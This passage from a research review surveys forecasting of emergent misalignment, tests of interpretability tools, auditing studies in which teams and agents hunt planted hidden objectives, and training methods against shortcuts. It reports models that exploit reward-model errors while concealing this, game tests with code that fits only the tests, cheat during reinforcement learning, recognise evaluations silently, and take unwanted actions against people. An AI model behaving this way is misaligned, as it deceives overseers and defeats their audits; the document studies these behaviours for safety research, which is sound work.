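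An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), found a similar difference for AI research in general. GPT-4.1 predicted the outcomes of research ideas with 51.9% accuracy, and with 77% accuracy after fine-tuning on the outcomes of past ideas.

This summary slightly understates how well reading the data works. The language model that scored 86% for Ye and colleagues was given only the data, though its task was probably easier because it did not have to predict whether a dataset would have any effect at all. In the *Alignment Forecasting* study, the coherence score used alone had an AUROC of 0.717, better than any model asked directly, and it uses no past results for the failure in question. The two models that produced the score, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were older than several of those that did worse, but their instructions listed what earlier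 experiments had found to drive emergent misalignment. So language models do poorly partly because they cannot identify what to look for in a dataset without being told.

It also gives too much credit to past runs. The best forecast in Hunter and colleagues' study required training two other models on the same data, which is closer to repeating an experiment than to predicting its result. Developers can still benefit from trying a dataset on a small model first, but this is least reliable when an effect grows with the model's ability. For instance, training a weak model on the insecure code would have given no warning of its effect on GPT-4.1.

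All of these figures come from models well behind the leading ones of late 2026 and mostly from small datasets. Multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data, GPT-4.1 chose slightly fewer misaligned options after training, but long simulated conversations showed no clear benefit over using the unfiltered data.

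Hunter and colleagues trained each model only once per trait and method, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect forecast is due to chance variation between runs. Even a forecaster with perfect understanding could not predict that variation from the data.

A record of past runs lets a developer forecast without knowing why a dataset has its effect, and that may be enough for routine decisions. It helps less with results like the bird names, which surprised people because nothing similar was on record. Chen and colleagues tested their method on new datasets and stronger models, but only for the same 16 failures it had learned from. They leave for later work whether such a method could predict a failure that nobody has yet named.

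## Tests of whether inspection reveals what a model learned

A developer who cannot predict what a model will learn from a dataset can still train the model and then inspect it. To test how well inspection works, researchers need models whose learned rule they already know, because otherwise it is hard to tell a correct account of a model from one that only sounds right. They train a model to follow a rule they chose, confirm by experiment that it does, and then see whether a tool or a team that doesn't know the rule can find it.

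### Heat maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map, or heat map, is the most common *post hoc explanation* for images, meaning an account of a model's decision that someone produces after training. The simplest version colours each pixel according to how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that describes the learned function should change completely. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives crisp outlines, produced nearly the same picture after the researchers had randomized the upper layers.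 They pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, gives similar pictures. A sharp outline of a bird may therefore show only where the bird's edges are, even if it seems to show that the network examined the bird.

Passing this check shows only that a map responds to the weights, not that a person could use the map to find a shortcut.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the harder test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it switched more than 85%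 of these images to the cue's class, and as sound only if it switched less than 10% for every cue and class.

They then tried three kinds of explanation.

- **Heat maps**, in four versions.
- **Concept scores.** The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method estimates how strongly the model's output for a class depends on it.
- **Influential training images.** The method ranks the training images by how much each one affected the model's result on a given image.

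Heat maps could confirm that a model used a visible cue the user already suspected. On hand X-rays bearing the tag, the maps of a faulty model, which relied on the tag, had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag (two unrelated images score close to 0). But the maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the sound model relied on it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background, and concept scores missed it even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

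Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
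| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is a weak response to a model whose predictions a hospital tag or its equivalent can change. Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, which suggests that they made people warier in general.

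### A signal that people miss

People may miss a cue because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they cannot recognise the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and faint noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

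On one set of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With influential training images, it was right 71% to 86% of the time even on the least helpful pictures, which neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class that the cue marked. So the explanations contained a good deal of information about the shortcut, often in a form that people do not notice.

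This narrows the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues but does not give developers a working tool. The classifier was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known, and a developer looking for an unknown cue has no such collection. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

### The right region and the wrong feature

Even an accurate heat map shows only where a model finds its evidence. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup-shaped hollow inside it. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma.

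The heat maps marked the disc and the edges of the picture, where the three cameras differed. Blacking out parts of the photographs also seemed to show that the networks used medical signs. Networks that saw only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for networks that saw everything except the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the disc-only networks' AUROC rose to 1.0. These networks evidently responded to the size of the visible area. A heat map would mark the same spot whether a network measured the disc's size or compared the disc with the cup. The size test used networks trained on cut-out discs, so it is only indirect evidence about networks trained on whole photographs.

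Masking worked better on chest X-rays. For all five conditions tested, networks trained on whole images did better when the researchers removed the lungs than when they removed everything else. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. This test requires knowing where the medical evidence should be, but not which cues to suspect. It shows that a shortcut probably exists but doesn't identify it, and the heat maps didn't always help identify it. Some marked a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart, which is a plausible correlation, while others marked areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

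### Addition by rotation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the algorithm that a network's weights carry out, and they have gone much further with very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later began to get the others right.

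They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. With a modulus of 7, each unit is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4:

1. The number 5 becomes an angle of 257.1°, and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, and a matching one for the sine. The total is 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°.
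3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle between *c* and the total. The answer 2 lies at exactly 102.9° and scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

The network therefore answers 2, which is 9 − 7. With a modulus of 113, one unit on a single circle would be a turn of only 3.2°, and the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once, on which one unit is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2°. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

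This explanation needed checking, because a person can fit an elegant one to almost any set of numbers. The researchers confirmed it by deleting rotations from the network's activity. Deleting any of the five made the network's answers worse, while deleting the others did little harm. Inspecting the weights also showed that the rotation algorithm developed gradually during the long period when the held-out score was still poor, progress that the score did not reveal.

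Not every network trained on this task uses this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared it with the one in nearly identical transformers whose attention step (the step that combines information from the two numbers) gave both numbers fixed, equal weight. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°, and doubling that angle gives 462.9°, the same total as before. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, as 1 and 4 do, their midpoint is close to the centre of the circle, so its direction gives only a weak signal. The researchers could recognise these networks because their confidence depended on the difference between the two numbers, which should not matter in the first algorithm. Other networks used more complicated methods or several methods at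 once.

Both kinds of network add correctly, so they have the same *learned function* and differ only in how they compute the answer. Testing their answers alone could not have revealed this difference. But the task had a known mathematical structure and a few thousand possible inputs, each with an exact right answer, and a person could recognise a rotation on sight. Investigators have no similar guide to what to look for in a model trained on web text.

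### Four teams and a hidden objective

For large language models, researchers have set a more modest goal than recovering the full algorithm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams could find one unwanted objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained the chatbot on documents describing these errors, then used supervised and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described only in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour, and not just a list of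 habits. The model did not usually reveal this tendency when asked.

Four teams who knew none of this audited the model. To succeed, a team had to trace one of the model's strange habits to errors in reward models and name more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | Found the objective | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
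| 2 | weights and training data | yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | no | over 14 | over 70 |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of possible features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the training passages that activate it most strongly. The only researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features and found one that responded to passages about errors in reward models. This took 90 minutes. The organisers had planned a single team with these tools but split it in two after this early success, so the result could have been two successful teams out of three instead of three out of four.

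Access to the training data made the biggest difference. All the successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts supplied. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only talked to the model and searched the data, so the data were its main advantage over Team 4, which identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Team 4 was also made up of outsiders and had one day less for the final stage, although it worked more hours than all the other teams combined.

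It is harder to judge how much interpretability contributed. Marks and colleagues later ran a simple search by meaning, using a small separate model and Team 1's sentence as the query, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so the feature may only have matched the topic of the sentence. In other cases the autoencoder did better than the search. Searching the data for a recipe that oddly includes chocolate returns other recipes, while the features active when the model writes such a recipe include some about reward models.

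Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that in practice there may be no small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with a model. The insecure code and the old bird names did not describe what models would learn from them, so a search for documents about evil AI or the 19th century would not have found them.

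In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone, which fails if the description leaves out too much. Automated investigators with this newer tool did better than those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true statements, so a description can still be wrong.

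### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A game with one model and four teams cannot establish which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and presenting code that merely fits the tests as a real solution. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. For each behaviour and training method, they made two versions of the model, one of which was harder to question about its behaviour.

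An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times. The agent could always converse with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
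| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The investigator starts the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped in particular cases but gave little benefit overall. In one set of audits, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 when it wrote the start of the model's answer with a helper.

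How the researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and were easier to question to 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and were harder to question. In the harder group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse. Having a model continue raw text revealed over 80% of the behaviours planted by documents, probably because it prompts the model to reproduce text like its training documents.

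This weakens the evidence from the auditing game, because its model had also learned from documents that stated the key facts. Developers normally fine-tune models on examples of good answers, which resemble the conversations more than the documents. So the lower success rates are probably the better guide to what an audit of an ordinary fine-tuned model would find.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. For the model that tailored its code to the tests, the autoencoder listed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two-thirds of the audits where agents could ask a model to continue raw text, they never did. Honesty steering misled them because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Some of these failures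 were due to the investigator, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. However, ten guesses are generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text has gone better, and tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

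The change came partly because the need has grown. The newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output see less of how it reached an answer. Claude and other systems have also taken unwanted actions against real people and computers, and Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering.

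Some researchers dispute that the original aim was too ambitious. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In an early image network, people could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99% to 100% of them. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to falls short of knowing what rule the neurons follow together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the idea some practical support. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning helped an auditor find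 hidden behaviours, including in models with emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rules that someone planted, and planting may leave traces that ordinary training does not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that emerged from millions of unrelated examples might be spread much more thinly. An investigator of a planted behaviour also knows that there is something to find, and so has a reason to keep looking that the developer of an apparently normal model doesn't have.

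In other respects the planted cases may be too hard. The bubbles in the insect photographs and the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays were in plain view, and nothing in the training had made those models harder to investigate. Low success rates on models built to be difficult may therefore understate how often inspection would find an ordinary shortcut.

Natural cases cannot easily settle whether inspection works, because nobody knows independently what the model learned. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions to examine it and found cases in which the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. They confirmed these findings with independent methods, which is a reasonable check on what the tool reported but does not measure what it missed.

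## Trials of methods for steering what is learned

A designer who finds or suspects a shortcut will want to train a model that does not use it. Researchers have tried many ways of doing this, mostly on data to which they added the shortcut themselves. The best methods restore a good deal of control, but the designer must know something about the shortcut in advance, and how much depends on the method.

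### Waterbirds

The standard test is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the sea. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

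| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would get 4,555 of these images right, or 95%, and every image in the two small groups wrong. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training did better, averaging 97.3% on new images, but it scored only 60.0% in its worst group. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a point.

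The network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but whatever it learned from those 56 did not work on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the training objective from the average loss over all examples to the highest average loss of any group. Suppose the average losses are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.1 for waterbirds on water, 0.6 for landbirds on water and 1.5 for waterbirds on land. The ordinary loss is then about 0.10, because most examples are in the first two groups, while the group DRO loss is 1.5. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

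Changing the objective was not enough. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss on all four groups falls almost to zero, which leaves little to improve in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective.

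Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example with a strong penalty on large weights. This penalty gave group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds. It lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that cannot fit every training image fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, though its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary training.

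To use the method, the designer has to know that the background is the misleading cue and label it in every training image. But a rough idea of the cue may be enough. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared to 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training.

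### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks usually do learn what birds look like from ordinary training, so retraining the whole network, as group DRO does, may not be necessary. They took an ordinarily trained network, whose worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images, and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy there was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on the grey images, but only 38.4% in the worst group on the usual ones.

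As in the two-cue problem, the network had learned the intended feature but gave too much weight to the cue. Most of a network turns an image into a list of features, and the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the last layer, training a new one in minutes on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. The table compares the result with other methods on Waterbirds.

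| Method | Where the designer must label backgrounds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Train twice, with more weight on the first model's errors | tuning images | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Discard images until the groups are equal | training and tuning images | 89.1% | not reported |
| Group DRO | training and tuning images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Retrain the last layer | tuning images, which also train the new layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

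The result in the third row is surprisingly good. The smallest group has 56 images, so making the four groups equal in size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet a network trained on those 224 did far better in the worst group than one trained on all 4,795. It helped that every network in the table had already trained on ImageNet and so did not have to learn to recognize birds from 224 images alone.

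Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, which paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks. They could recover the photograph's class from the network's features with high accuracy when the digit correctly predicted the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it did so in all of them. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough for a network to learn a feature, even if the network then makes little use of it.

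The method was also much weaker against the preference for texture. Retraining the last layer on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape share from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them had raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

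### Looking for what stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method of the same name for designers who know that their data came from several places but not which cue differs between them. The paper uses the example of pictures of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can learn to classify the landscape. But if 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies between countries, while cows have the same shape in both. Shuffling the data together, as is usual, destroys this information.

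The method looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. In its practical form, it minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇*w* *R*ₑ(*w*Φ)‖²], with *w* = 1,

where *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, Φ is the network's output and *w* is a number that multiplies that output. The second term is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. The designer sets λ, which determines how much this term counts.

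Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on sorting coloured digits into low and high, a task the starvation experiments later reused. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that relies on colour should therefore be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, but a single classifier can't do both. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in each, so a network that relies on shape can be equally confident in both. On the test images, where colour usually pointed to the wrong label, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

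The result is impressive because nobody told the network that colour was the problem. But the new method scored only 70.8% on the training environments, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training, which makes it hard to choose λ and the other settings. Designers normally keep the version that does best on held-out data from the training environments, and here that is the version that relies most on colour.

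In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared invariant risk minimisation with ordinary training on the coloured digits, testing on each environment in turn and averaging the results. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used images from the test environment instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method can remove a cue that nobody has named, but in this comparison it did so only when the researchers had examples of the conditions in which the cue fails.

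### Careful ordinary training

The coloured digits were one of seven datasets in their comparison, which covered nine training methods and 45,900 networks. Most of the other datasets test a network on a kind of picture it hasn't trained on, such as sketches when it has seen only photographs, paintings and cartoons. With the usual way of choosing settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen environments, group DRO 65.5% and the best of the special methods 67.2%. They tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them.

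Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ordinary training beat every earlier published result they compared it with on four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and shifts in colour. They acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same treatment. They also describe random changes as a way to remove features, since a network can hardly rely on exact colours if they keep changing. A designer who chooses which changes to make is using knowledge of which features shouldn't matter, so ordinary training here includes some steering.

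In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved the ordinary method further by tuning the length of training, the network's starting weights and some other choices that earlier comparisons had neglected. The tuned method outperformed all the leading special methods on the same collection of datasets.

These findings do not carry over to Waterbirds, where the researchers know the cue, have labels for it and can identify exactly which group does worst. Tuning matters there too, with ordinary training scoring between 6.7% and 74.9% in the worst group depending on the settings. But even the best of these scores is far below what methods that use background labels achieve. The special methods seem to help when the designer can give them information that ordinary training does not use, and to add little otherwise.

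### Knowing the cue in advance

Some methods train without background labels but still use them for tuning. Training twice, for example, uses the first model's errors as a guide to the rare groups, but its designers choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on images with labelled backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues write that virtually all methods in this literature use such labels for tuning, including those that do not train on them.

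That was still true in late 2025. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its new method had the highest worst-group accuracy on four datasets, including Waterbirds. The researchers selected the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. The remaining progress is therefore mostly in using knowledge of the cue better, and less in doing without it.

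Knowing the groups may not be enough if the images within a group differ between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) addresses this problem for rare groups. The worry is realistic because the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. New ones might show other species or other kinds of forest, and a method that protects the group as it appeared in training offers no guarantee for those.

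Waterbirds is also easier for designers than most real problems. Its makers split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the tuning images, which they could do because they controlled how the images were made. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if those images were as unbalanced as the training set. Designers also have to notice a feature, such as the background in Waterbirds or the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs, before they can group images by it.

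### Building human priorities into the loss

A designer may know exactly what matters and still do harm by putting it into the training objective. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so developers often weight errors on pneumonia images more heavily in the loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with the simpler one of training the network with an unweighted loss and then adjusting its predictions.

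They supposed that a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If an X-ray has a true probability *q* of showing pneumonia, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

*p* = 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

A network trained with the weights should learn to output *p* directly. Alternatively, an ordinary network can estimate *q*, and the designer can apply the formula afterwards. Autor and colleagues compared the two methods by weighted loss. Over five runs, the adjusted predictions had an average loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the network trained with the weights, although this measure ought to favour the network trained to minimise it. Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss for three other chest conditions and for two sets of ordinary photographs.

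Their explanation is that a loss function determines both which predictions are best, given what the network has learned, and how much the network gains from learning more. The weights correct the predictions but reduce the gain from further learning. For example, if two patients have true probabilities of 10% and 50%, the best weighted predictions are 92% and 99%, so the network gains little from learning to tell the patients apart. With the unweighted loss, the best predictions are 10% and 50%, so the network gains much more from learning the difference.

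The practical gain was smaller than the difference in loss suggests. When the researchers scored only the final diagnoses, adjusting predictions after training was 5.8% better than weighted training for pneumonia but no better for an enlarged heart. Weighted training beat an unweighted network with unadjusted predictions, so the priorities have to be applied either during training or afterwards. The theory does not rule out that weights could help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

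Group DRO also weights the loss, and it works. But Autor and colleagues' weights, unlike group DRO's, depend only on the diagnosis, so a formula applied to the network's output can replace them. Such a formula would not correct the errors on waterbirds on land, because the model's probabilities for those pictures are already wrong and the output does not show which pictures they are. Retraining the last layer does follow a similar order to applying a formula, since ordinary training learns the features first and the designer then decides how to use them.

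### Asking for the flaw during training

Developers of language models can rarely sort their training data into four labelled groups, but they may know that a set of otherwise useful examples has a particular flaw, such as code that passes the supplied tests without solving the problem. In *inoculation prompting*, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both proposed in 2025, the developer keeps the flawed answers but adds a request for the flaw to each fine-tuning prompt, such as a request for code that works only on the supplied tests. The developer leaves that request out when the model is in use.

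In a small demonstration by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts stated that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered English questions in English.

The loss function helps explain why this works. Suppose a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 1% without the request and 90% with it. The request then lowers the loss on that answer from 4.6 to 0.1, so training on it should change the weights much less. In gradient starvation, a dominant cue similarly limits what the model learns from other cues, but here the designer chooses what learning to limit. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, and Wichers and colleagues found that requests that bring out the flaw more strongly before training also protect better against it.

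The experiments on emergent misalignment include an unplanned example: training on insecure code did not make models misaligned when the user had asked for the code to be insecure. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that telling a model in one line during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable reduced its misalignment in other situations by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated on almost every task where it could.

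An inoculated model has still learned the flaw and may show it under prompts like those used in training. Instructions added after training are a weaker protection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model, given the same instruction, accepted none.

Another proposed method is meant to confine a habit to the prompt under which the model learned it. It adds a training penalty that grows as the model's answers under a reference persona move away from its original answers. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this lowered the rate of cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The developer has to choose which persona to protect, but that may be easier than listing everything that could go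 wrong with it.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* acts on the model's internal activity and leaves both prompts and answers alone. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025. They look for directions in the model's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and remove those directions throughout fine-tuning. If *h* is a snapshot of the activity and *v* is a direction of length 1, the operation is

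*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In one method, researchers remove a concept from the model during training, so that the model has to learn the task without using it. They stop removing the concept once training ends. For models trained on insecure code, this made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without making the models worse at the coding task they were trained on. The researchers did not change any training examples or add examples of how they wanted the models to behave outside that task.

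This method requires less prior knowledge, because a developer can find the concept by looking inside the model instead of having to think of it beforehand. Someone must still recognise the direction as unwanted, so the weaknesses of the inspection tools also limit the method. A concept such as "malicious character" is easy to reject on sight, but it might be harder to recognise whatever transmits a preference for owls through lists of numbers.

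Another approach is to judge the model's decisions without identifying what prompted them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue during reinforcement learning that raised needless web searches by up to 39 percentage points. They removed the effect by penalising every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* seems to need no knowledge of the flaw. The developer trains a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded, or to imitate the best of several answers it has produced itself. This saves labour because nobody has to write the right answers, but it relies on the model's stable behaviour being good.

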